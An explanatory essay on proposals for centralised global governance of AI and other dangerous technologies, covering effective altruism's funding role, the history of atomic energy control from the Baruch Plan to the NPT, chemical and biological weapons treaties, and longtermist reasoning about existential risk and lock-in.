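# Centralised Global Governance of Advanced Technologies: The Case For It, Its Critics, and the Power of Philanthropy

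## What is centralised global governance of technology, and how is effective altruism connected to it?

Centralised global governance of technology means giving one international body, or one group of states acting together, binding authority over a technology across borders. Advocates propose it for technologies that could cause a worldwide catastrophe: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and, especially in recent years, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many advocates have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and directs money and careers to them. Critics worry about how a world authority might use its power. Some also object to the influence that a few private donors, and the experts they fund, have had on the debate.

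Proposals vary widely in how much authority they would centralise. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) defines centralisation as the degree to which a single institution coordinates, oversees or regulates an issue. Trade is highly centralised because the World Trade Organization (WTO) covers most of it, while environmental policy is spread across hundreds of separate and sometimes overlapping agreements. Separate agreements can conflict. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, states encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to replace ozone-depleting chemicals, but hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to fix the contradiction. A single institution, however, can be slow to build (the Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force),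 and it gives lobbyists one convenient target.

### Degrees of centralisation

The weakest arrangement is information sharing, in which governments pool what they know but still make every decision themselves. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for this purpose in August 2025, and appointed its 40 members the following February from more than 2,600 applicants. The panel assesses the opportunities and risks of non-military AI every year, but according to the United Nations' *FAQ* it "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". In its preliminary report, released on 1 July (United Nations, 2026), the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. No government has to act on that warning, so on a strict reading the panel is not centralised governance.

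Common standards go a little further. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) manages over 12,000 standards and recommended practices for air travel, and a new one typically takes about two years from proposal to adoption. According to ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices*, each state must either put a standard into practice or notify the organisation of the difference, so a government can opt out if it gives notice.

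Inspection lets outsiders check compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, uses technical measures called safeguards to verify that states are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses. States accept safeguards by signing agreements, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign one. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites.

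Licensing changes the default so that a developer must get permission before going ahead. No global body licenses AI today, but the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, has proposed how one might in its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. Low-risk AI would need no international regulation. Higher-risk systems would need a licence based on common safety standards. Developers could build very high-risk systems only inside a joint international laboratory, and nobody could build systems with the most extreme risks until sufficient safety measures existed.

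That joint laboratory is already a monopoly on developing one class of system. The most detailed plans for a monopoly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do all the cognitive work people can do. Definitions vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, while a definition popular among developers requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far above us as we are above frogs. They fear that a race between the United States and China to build it could end with one side overtaken, with a war, or with humans losing control of the technology.

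A treaty has to state what it forbids, which is difficult with a vague term like AGI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a limit based on computation instead. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI above this limit, which they suggest setting at 10^24 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps). Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs, track the specialised chips, and restrict chip exports to countries that stayed outside the consortium or broke its rules. The consortium's laboratory would have no internet connection, and members would share the benefits.

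Hausenloy and colleagues want all this because they think inspection comes too late, since a system might become dangerous while it is still in training. They acknowledge several weaknesses. Computing power stops being a good measure if developers learn to build strong models with less of it, and the only remedy they offer is to keep lowering the limit and monitoring more closely. Putting all the safety research in one place could also slow it down. They don't address whether states would agree to the plan. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) adds another drawback: a single global project, if it succeeded, could become powerful relative to any one of its member states.

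A world government would be a general authority, with technology as one subject among many. None exists, and Cihon and colleagues point out that some fragmentation will always remain without one. In 1948 a committee at the University of Chicago under Robert Hutchins, who then led the university, published a draft constitution for a federal world republic, but no state adopted it.

Supporting one of these arrangements does not commit someone to supporting another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would set safeguard standards for the most advanced AI, monitor and inspect developers, and help spread access and benefits. The agency would promote frontier development and make it safer, but would have no mandate to prevent it. This is close to the opposite of MAGIC, although both plans borrow from nuclear inspection.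 The plans also rest on different assumptions about whether inspectors can catch a dangerous system in time. If they can, the case for a monopoly is much weaker.

A monopoly needs inspectors to check that no one else is building, but inspections can exist without a monopoly. After many decades of work, neither ICAO nor the IAEA has become the world's sole builder of aircraft or reactors. A sceptic could fairly reply that a register of chips and a corps of inspectors would make a later monopoly easier to impose. That political worry is reasonable, but it has to be argued for a particular institution, given its voting rules and limits, and it doesn't show that a supporter of inspections secretly wants a monopoly.

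### Effective altruism and its turn towards catastrophe

Effective altruism began as an argument about charity. In 2009 Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher influenced by the ethicist Peter Singer, decided to give a large part of his income to effective charities. That November Ord, fellow philosopher William MacAskill and Bernadette Young, Ord's wife and then a physician in training, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least 10% of their income to the charities they judge most effective. It had 64 members by the end of its first year (Giving What We Can, *Our history*). According to MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, seventeen people involved in founding the Centre for Effective Altruism chose the movement's name by a democratic process on 3 December 2011.

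MacAskill defines effective altruism as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and then using those findings to try to improve the world. He tentatively takes "good" to mean people's wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. He insists that he is describing a project, not making a claim about what anyone is obliged to do. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% did not want the definition to include any duty to make sacrifices.

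The definition doesn't mention treaties or world agencies, and a person could accept all of it while wanting less international authority than exists now. But this is limited evidence of what the movement supports. MacAskill says openly that he designed the definition partly to make the idea acceptable to people with many different moral views, so it naturally leaves out anything divisive. It tells us little about where the movement's members have put their time and money, and critics are entitled to judge the movement by those choices.

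Over the following years, much of that time and money went to preventing catastrophes. The reasoning comes largely from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Puel (2026), in *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?*, describes it as a current that grew out of effective altruism, and many members who give to malaria charities don't rely on it. Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as people alive today, that they may make up most of the people who will ever live, and that what we do now can affect how their lives go, or whether they live at all.

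Longtermism directs attention to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. If the future could hold vast numbers of people, even a small reduction in such a risk has very large expected value. These risks also cross borders, so a country that strictly regulates its own laboratories gets little protection from a pandemic or a runaway AI system that starts elsewhere. This is why many longtermists become interested in global coordination.

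By 2019 MacAskill could list helping to make technical AI safety a mainstream research area among the movement's achievements, alongside providing bednets against malaria and sparing hens from cages. Many members went to work on AI safety at the leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. The movement grew steadily until 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been the best-known face of effective altruism, was later convicted of fraud. The movement has recovered only recently. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that AI safety now gets the most emphasis of any cause, while global health and development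 still receives much more money. Robinson has an interest in how the movement looks, but his distinction between emphasis and funding is useful because influencing a policy debate may cost far less than running a malaria programme.

### Funders, grantees and advisers

A foundation holds private wealth for charitable purposes and gives it away as grants. A grantee is whoever receives a grant, such as a university department, a think tank, a campaign group or sometimes a single researcher. The main funder connected with effective altruism is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Strictly speaking, it is a funder and adviser, and most of the wealth behind it belongs to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In the announcement of its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) takes credit for having "jumpstarted the field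 of AI safety and security" from 2015 onwards by supporting researchers and organisations that work on technical safety and governance. It has directed over $4 billion to all its causes since 2014, and it now also advises other donors.

Coefficient Giving defends this role by arguing that the market underfunds safety, because AI companies collect the rewards of moving fast while the risks are uncertain, distant and borne largely by other people. Someone else therefore has to fund it. In the same announcement, Coefficient Giving concedes that philanthropy has poor feedback loops. A donor who keeps backing the wrong ideas may not run out of money the way a company that keeps failing does.

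An advisory body is a group of experts that makes recommendations to a government or an international organisation but has no power to enact them. Although its members have no vote, they can outline what states later agree to. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General convened a temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI, whose final report in 2024 proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly created both by consensus in August 2025. There was nothing improper in this influence, since advisers are appointed to make such proposals.

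### Two worries about power

One fear in this debate concerns the power of a world authority. That power would be legal and ultimately coercive. The authority could forbid research, send inspectors or punish a country that refused them. Even a fairly narrow institution can have influence beyond its remit. Cihon and colleagues describe how the WTO became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules.

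The other fear concerns private donors and the experts around them. They can influence which questions get studied, which think tanks survive, and who is available to advise ministers, but they can't forbid anything. Evidence for one fear is not evidence for the other, because donors might have far too much sway over a debate that produces nothing stronger than an annual report, and an oppressive world agency could arise without philanthropic funding.

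Many people who want global coordination came to it by routes other than effective altruism. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called in September 2026 for agreed red lines and independent verification, as reported in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* (Katanich, 2026). He objected to the concentration of power in the "handful of men" who run the AI companies. The economics commentator Martin Wolf has argued for a technological disarmament pact between the United States and China, in *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026). The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures, want a treaty that would create an international AI safety agency. In 2024 Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland who then chaired the group, objected on its behalf that private companies make too many of the decisions about AI. *How to Govern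 the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) makes a case for inspection and cites the ways governments have handled nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the international body that inspects for chemical weapons.

Many effective altruists oppose centralisation, and longtermism gives them a reason to. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would count as a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and therefore as an existential risk, so a longtermist can oppose a world authority for fear that it might become such a dictatorship. Researchers at institutes close to the movement expressed milder caution early on. Cihon and Maas were affiliated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord also worked, when they and Kemp warned that locking in an inadequate structure could be worse than fragmentation. The views of effective altruists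 who took jobs at AI companies are harder to judge. MAGIC would outlaw their employers' most advanced work, but some of them may still favour strict limits.

People who want AI stopped have criticised that closeness to the companies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has become too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future over to AI, and that others should take the lead.

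## What happened when states tried to put atomic energy under one world authority?

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how states could keep atomic energy for peaceful use. Only the United States had the bomb, so the other members looked to it for a plan. Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which passed the problem to five consultants: the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, three company executives, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal dam and power agency. They worked on it for seven weeks, and the result, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, came out in March.

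### An authority that would own the mines

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) began by looking for a workable inspection system. All five became convinced that inspection alone would not be enough.

Producing nuclear power and building a bomb require most of the same steps. A country mines and refines uranium. It can then enrich the uranium (raise the share of the isotope that splits easily) or put it in a reactor to make plutonium. Enriched uranium and plutonium can both be used in fuel or weapons. If a treaty let every country do all this and banned only building weapons, inspectors would have to judge what each country intended.

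A single enrichment plant of the kind the Americans had built would also need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want to spend their careers looking for other people's bad faith. Without good scientists, the inspectors would fall behind and would not know to look for a factory that used a principle they had never heard of. Meanwhile, each country would watch its rivals stockpile uranium legally, and the fear this caused would give it a reason to cheat.

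So the consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from countries. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium (a metal that can be turned into bomb material). It would run the mines, the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could get licences for safer work, such as making medical tracers, running small research reactors and, eventually, generating power with "denatured" fuel that was hard to turn into a bomb.

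This would have made the inspector's job much easier. If nobody else could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. And because the Authority's staff would be doing research and running plants, they would know at least as much as anyone trying to fool them.

The Authority would have no army to protect its plants, so it would spread them around the world. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would have their own to fall back on. The consultants thought a country would need about a year after a seizure to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat. The system would therefore give other governments warning, and the consultants left it to them to decide how to respond.

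Barnard and colleagues also wanted to leave as much as possible under national control, because they feared that too much centralisation would make nations think they were giving up too much for security. They admitted that the scheme depended on a lucky fact of physics, since control would be vastly harder if someone could get atomic energy out of clay or iron.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

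President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. His speech to the Commission on 14 June, now known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority and added punishment. He listed five offences, including possession of a bomb and seizure of one of the Authority's plants, and asked for penalties as immediate and certain as possible. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a punishment, so Baruch wanted to remove the veto in atomic cases. He argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, and that a long debate would use up that time.

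According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study written for the US Congress, Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed sanctions. They thought sanctions were politically unworkable at the time, and told Baruch that absolute security was unattainable anyway. The proposal was also awkward for an American to make, because the United States had strongly supported the veto when states negotiated the UN Charter. It had done so because it would not let other countries order its forces into action without its consent.

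Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer five days later. He wanted a ban first. States would sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. They would then have to pass laws against violations within six months, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that week. International control would come afterwards, and Gromyko said very little about what form it would take. In July he told a committee of the Commission that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

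The order of the steps mattered at least as much as the veto, since each side proposed that the other take the first big risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Authority would start by surveying and taking control of uranium, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the whole system was working. The Americans never said exactly when that would be. Moscow would have had to let foreign geologists survey its territory while its rival still had the only bombs in the world. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would scrap its bombs in exchange for a promise that nobody could check, and the Soviets themselves admitted that a second agreement on control might never follow.

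Moscow made some concessions. Soviet cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, suggested calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and that Stalin agreed. Molotov said he suggested this because the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for leaving control out.

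On 31 December 1946 the Commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals. Ten members voted for it, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Talks continued until November 1949. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

### Why the plan failed

The terms of Baruch's plan were partly to blame for its failure. Wu cites the view that Baruch's stand on the veto let the Soviets reject the plan by defending the Charter, without having to say whether they would accept the Authority itself. In 1947 the Soviets offered to let the control body decide some matters by majority vote, but the Americans apparently never explored which ones. Even if Baruch had dropped the veto clause on the first day, the two sides would still have disagreed about who should disarm first, and the plan would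 still have put foreigners in charge of Soviet uranium mines. Lilienthal's version had both problems too.

The American monopoly on the bomb explains more of the failure. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to balance the large Soviet army. American estimates of how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb ranged from five to 25 years, so waiting for better terms seemed to carry little risk. The United States also tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, which probably made agreement harder.

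In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. A recollection that old is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with how early the programme began. Still, Stalin might have been willing to trade the programme away after starting it, and the Americans were also building bombs while they negotiated. The cables don't settle whether he was willing. They show Stalin and Molotov editing resolutions with great care, which they would have done whether they wanted a deal or only wanted to look reasonable.

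Distrust also contributed, though it is hard to separate from the other causes. The Soviet government feared foreigners in positions of authority on its soil, and American officials assumed that any violator would be the Soviet Union or one of its allies. Both sides had reasons for their suspicion. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, and they think the US administration had given up hope by the middle of 1946. They also warn against reading too much into a single case. Still, the monopoly and Stalin's programme seem to have been the main causes, and a better-drafted plan would probably have failed too.

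### The case for a world government

Some people thought the American plan was too small. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Albert Einstein argued for a world government, and the draft constitution from Chicago came out of the same movement. They reasoned that an agency controlling one weapon would leave countries free to fight each other, and that a country fighting for survival would build whatever weapons it could. In a joint manifesto of 1955, Russell and Einstein predicted that both sides would start making hydrogen bombs as soon as a war broke out, whatever agreements they had signed beforehand.

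*Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) summarises Russell's four conditions for a stable scientific society. The first was a single world government with a monopoly on all military force. The other three, which depended to some extent on the first, were enough economic equality to end envy, a low birth rate everywhere, and room for individual initiative. Einstein admitted in 1945 that he feared the tyranny of a world government, but he feared another war more.

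The point about motive is good, and the UN Commission never really answered it. But a world government needs far more trust than the Atomic Development Authority did, and states that refused to give up control of their uranium mines were unlikely to give up their armies. When Einstein appealed to the UN General Assembly in 1947, four leading Soviet scientists replied that world government would be a cover for capitalist domination. Russell was for a time willing to have the West threaten the Soviet Union with war to get international control, which risked the war that the scheme was supposed to prevent.

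The two men's manifesto led to something much looser, the Pugwash conferences, which brought scientists from both blocs together to talk about nuclear danger. Sundaram points out that the conferences had no strong centre and that national groups ran them in their own ways.

### Inspection after all

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy, which opened in 1957 as the IAEA. It runs no mines or power stations. Countries kept control of the dangerous stages of the work and the agency checked on them, which is roughly the arrangement that Lilienthal's group had rejected.

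Most of its inspection work now rests on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The treaty lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. Every other member promises never to get any and to accept inspection of all its nuclear material. In return, these members get a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. That promise has no deadline, and the five don't have to accept the same inspections.

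Many of the other members resent this, but in 1995 they agreed to extend the NPT indefinitely, which gave away much of their leverage. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the NPT and built bombs.

The inspections are a kind of accountancy. A government reports how much nuclear material it has, where the material is and each time it moves. Inspectors check these records by counting, weighing and sampling the material, and they leave seals and cameras to cover the gaps between visits. The agency defines a "significant quantity", roughly what a first bomb would need, as 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. It tries to detect a loss of that size before anyone could turn the material into a weapon, so it checks separated plutonium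 about once a month and ordinary reactor fuel about once a year.

Inspection works much better on material that a government has declared than on material it has hidden. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. Iraq was enriching uranium by a method that the wartime American project had used and that hardly anyone expected to see again. In 1946 the consultants had warned about this sort of surprise.

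The agency then did better at detecting violations in North Korea, but nobody stopped the country from building a bomb. The government said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors analysed samples in 1992 and found that it must have done so several times. They asked to see two more sites, and North Korea refused. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

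In 1997 the agency introduced an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and short-notice access to more places. States must agree to it separately. Even so, an Iranian opposition group, not the agency, publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and American and British intelligence uncovered Libya's secret programme.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* says that most assessments find the International Atomic Energy Agency remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards and monitoring for violations. Critics who oppose using the agency as a model for AI sometimes call it a failure, but the number of nuclear powers supports the more favourable view. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and sixty years later there were nine. Inspections don't fully explain this,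 since many countries relied on an ally's weapons for protection or found the bomb too expensive. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them for its own political reasons, and the agency checked the country's records afterwards.

Lilienthal's consultants were right about how inspection would go wrong but too pessimistic about the results. They were also trying to solve a harder problem than the NPT did, because they wanted to prevent an arms race between the great powers, and the NPT mostly left those powers alone.

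### Germs and gas

Two later treaties come close to a natural experiment on whether inspectors matter. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state or one of its allies may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it on an enormous scale. Soon after signing, it set up a network of supposedly civilian laboratories called Biopreparat, which worked on turning anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The outside world learned the size of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989; President Boris Yeltsin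 admitted to it in 1992.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the convention as a warning that arms control may bring little security without credible verification. That seems right, but inspectors might not have caught the Soviets. A plant that grows anthrax looks a lot like a plant that makes vaccine, and the staff can clean it out before inspectors arrive. UN inspectors in Iraq had far more power than any normal treaty would give them, and they still needed four years, until 1995, to get the government to admit that it had made biological weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

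The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a proper inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their weapons and destroy them under inspectors' supervision, and inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote to stop it. This rule denies any single state a veto, as Baruch had wanted for atomic energy, but no member has ever used it. Members declared more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in total, and the United States destroyed the last of them in 2023.

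Syria tested the system hardest. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened to bomb the country. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries shipped them out and destroyed them within about a year, during a civil war. But the declaration was false, and inspectors kept finding gaps in it. In 2017 Syrian forces used sarin again. A joint UN and OPCW investigation blamed the government, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of its mandate. OPCW members voted to let their own staff name the culprits, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

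That is a mild punishment for gassing people. The inspectors got rid of most of a large arsenal and identified who had used what was left, which is far more than anyone managed with Biopreparat. But they couldn't punish a government whose ally had a veto on the Security Council, as Baruch had feared in 1946.

### What makes a technology easier to control

The planners could hope to control atomic weapons by controlling uranium, because every bomb needed it, at least as a starting material, and enriching it took large, conspicuous plants. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) makes a similar point about nuclear energy, which relies on well-defined techniques and on materials that are unevenly spread around the world. Germs are harder to control, because a small sample can grow into a large stock and breweries and vaccine plants already have the equipment to grow it.

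Governments are also more likely to accept inspections that reveal little beyond what inspectors need to check. Civilian and military nuclear plants look alike, but there are few of them and they are separate from the rest of the economy, so a government can let inspectors in without revealing much else. Peaceful and military biology also look alike, but the equipment is spread through a whole industry with secrets to protect, so inspections would reveal more.

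Countries also give up weapons more readily when they don't value them much. Armies had found that gas did little against trained troops with masks, and the great powers agreed to destroy their chemical weapons while keeping their nuclear ones. Agreement is harder still when one country is already ahead, as the United States was in 1946, because any plan then requires the leader to give up its lead and the others to trust that it will.

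AI looks harder to control than uranium on most of these points. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies are building AI, that it is already spread through the economy, and that nuclear work is easier to verify. They add that extra bombs bring little once a country can be sure of hitting back after an attack, whereas nobody knows where the military value of AI would level off. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents a more hopeful view and treats the nuclear and chemical treaties as the strongest precedents for binding rules with inspections.

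Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, expects bans on AI development to fail because many nations would never give up a capability that their adversaries are advancing. The 1946 talks support this reasoning for the two leading powers, but the NPT is evidence against it for nearly all other countries. More than 180 of them renounced nuclear weapons, although many had a nuclear-armed ally.

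## Why do longtermists give global coordination so much weight?

The nuclear record suggests that a strong international authority is hard to set up, and that a weaker one fails to stop some cheating. Many longtermists still want to try international governance of newer technologies, because they think far more is at stake than the lives of people now alive. The best-known statement of this view is *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

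### Counting future lives

Bostrom starts with a deliberately conservative scenario in which humanity never leaves Earth, its population settles at one billion, and it lasts another billion years, until the planet becomes less habitable. If people live for a hundred years on average, there will be 10^16 future lives, more than a million for each person alive today.

If someone could cut the chance of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point (10^-8), the expected gain would be 10^-8 × 10^16 lives, or a hundred million lives. Space travel would make the number much bigger. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites a later estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill of 10^36 lives if people settle the Milky Way.

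The multiplication relies on the disputed assumption that a happy life that never happens is a loss comparable to a death. Some philosophers think adding happy people to the world is neither good nor bad in itself, so they would leave most of the 10^16 lives out of the calculation.

Bostrom concludes from this reasoning that people trying to do good impartially should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls this rule "maxipok". Under it, an altruist choosing between making the world a bit richer and a bit safer should nearly always choose safety. In an earlier paper, he called reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

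### Why countries underinvest in everyone's safety

The argument for involving governments, rather than simply giving money to researchers, comes from economics. Safety from a worldwide catastrophe is a public good, which means a country benefits from it whether or not it helped to pay.

Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world. A country with 5% of the world's people would get about $5 billion of that benefit, so it would lose money by paying alone and would rather wait for someone else to do it. A country that develops a dangerous technology keeps much of the profit, while everyone shares the risk. By Bostrom's count, nearly all the lives at stake are those of future people, who can't vote or pay.

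Unity can only help so much, though. *High risk, low reward* (2023), another paper by David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, points out that at least two countries already contain more than 15% of the world's population. Merging everyone into a single state would multiply such a country's reason to reduce the risk by less than seven, and a country with 5% of the population would see its reason multiplied by only twenty. Increases of that size would transform a government's safety budget, but they are tiny next to a number like 10^16. A united world could also be just as short-sighted as a divided one, since its voters would be the same people.

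The public-good argument also supports sharing costs better than it supports a world authority. Countries can share costs by treaty, as they did to protect the ozone layer. The case for an authority with real power over its members also depends on the claim that some countries would cheat or refuse to join, and that even one such country could endanger the rest.

### The same reasoning against central power

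A permanent world dictatorship would also be an existential catastrophe, so the enormous number of future lives at stake is a reason to avoid anything that makes one more likely. A regime that destroyed 90% of the future's value would be 90% as bad as extinction.

An example shows how finely balanced this can be. The figures are purely illustrative. Give a good future a value of 1 and a catastrophe a value of 0. Without a world authority, the risk of catastrophe is 10%, so the expected value of the future is 0.90. An authority would cut that risk to 6%. But if humanity avoids the catastrophe, there is now a chance q that the authority becomes permanent and oppressive, and destroys 90% of the future's value. The expected value with the authority is

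0.94 × (1 − 0.9q).

If q is 3%, this comes to about 0.915, and the authority is worth having. If q is 5%, it comes to about 0.898, and the world is slightly better off without it. The break-even point is about 4.7%, and it moves a lot when the other made-up numbers change:

| Catastrophic risk with the authority (10% without it) | Value that lock-in destroys | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 90% | 4.7% |
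| 8% | 90% | 2.4% |
| 2% | 90% | 9.1% |
| 6% | 50% | 8.5% |

Nobody can measure q, because no world authority of this kind has ever existed. An expert who says 3% cannot show that a colleague who says 5% is wrong. Two longtermists with the same values and the same fear of extinction can therefore disagree about whether to support such an authority.

The example also assumes no risk of lock-in without an authority, which favours the critics. A country or company that won a race to build superintelligence might become a dictator too. If the chance of that is already 2%, the authority breaks even at a q of about 6.6%. The case for an authority therefore depends on how much it adds to the risk of tyranny, and a well-designed one might even reduce that risk.

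Maxipok handles some of these trade-offs badly. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives the example of a hypothetical world government that cuts the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. But the future also becomes more authoritarian and less diverse, and permanently loses 5% of its value. On the scale above, the world government lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. Someone who follows maxipok would still choose it, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

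One defence of Bostrom's view is that likely futures may fall into two groups, very good and very bad, with little in between. One reason is that any reasonably good civilisation might keep improving until it was close to ideal. If so, a permanent 5% loss would be rare. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a permanent dictator could make the world almost anything from terrible to excellent, depending on what the dictator wanted, and might learn what was morally right and not care. Different groups could also divide up the future's resources and use them well or badly. These replies seem strong enough to rule out maxipok as a guide to designing institutions, although it may still work for choosing between charities.

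The same paper considers lock-in of some kind this century at least as likely as extinction. This estimate doesn't give a value for q, because a lock-in could be good or merely mediocre, and most routes to one don't need a world authority. But it does show that these longtermists take the danger seriously. They suggest requiring states to reauthorise major international laws at intervals, so that a bad institution could lapse.

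### Is cutting risk worth so much?

Thorstad accepts most of the longtermists' ethics for the sake of argument but disputes their arithmetic. In the simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, every century has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The future is then worth (1 − r)/r centuries, which is only four centuries if the risk is 20% and 999 if it is 0.1%.

In this model, cutting the risk by some fraction in this century alone gains the same fraction of one century's value, whatever the starting risk. Halving the risk is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A higher starting risk means a bigger cut in percentage points, but it also leaves a shorter expected future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. The authority in the worked example, which cuts the risk by two-fifths, would be worth 0.4 of a century if it acted only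 once, which is still a great deal of good but not an astronomical amount.

This exposes a gap in Bostrom's calculation. To have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need a risk below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%, roughly a hundred thousand times higher. So Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives depends on later centuries being far safer than this one.

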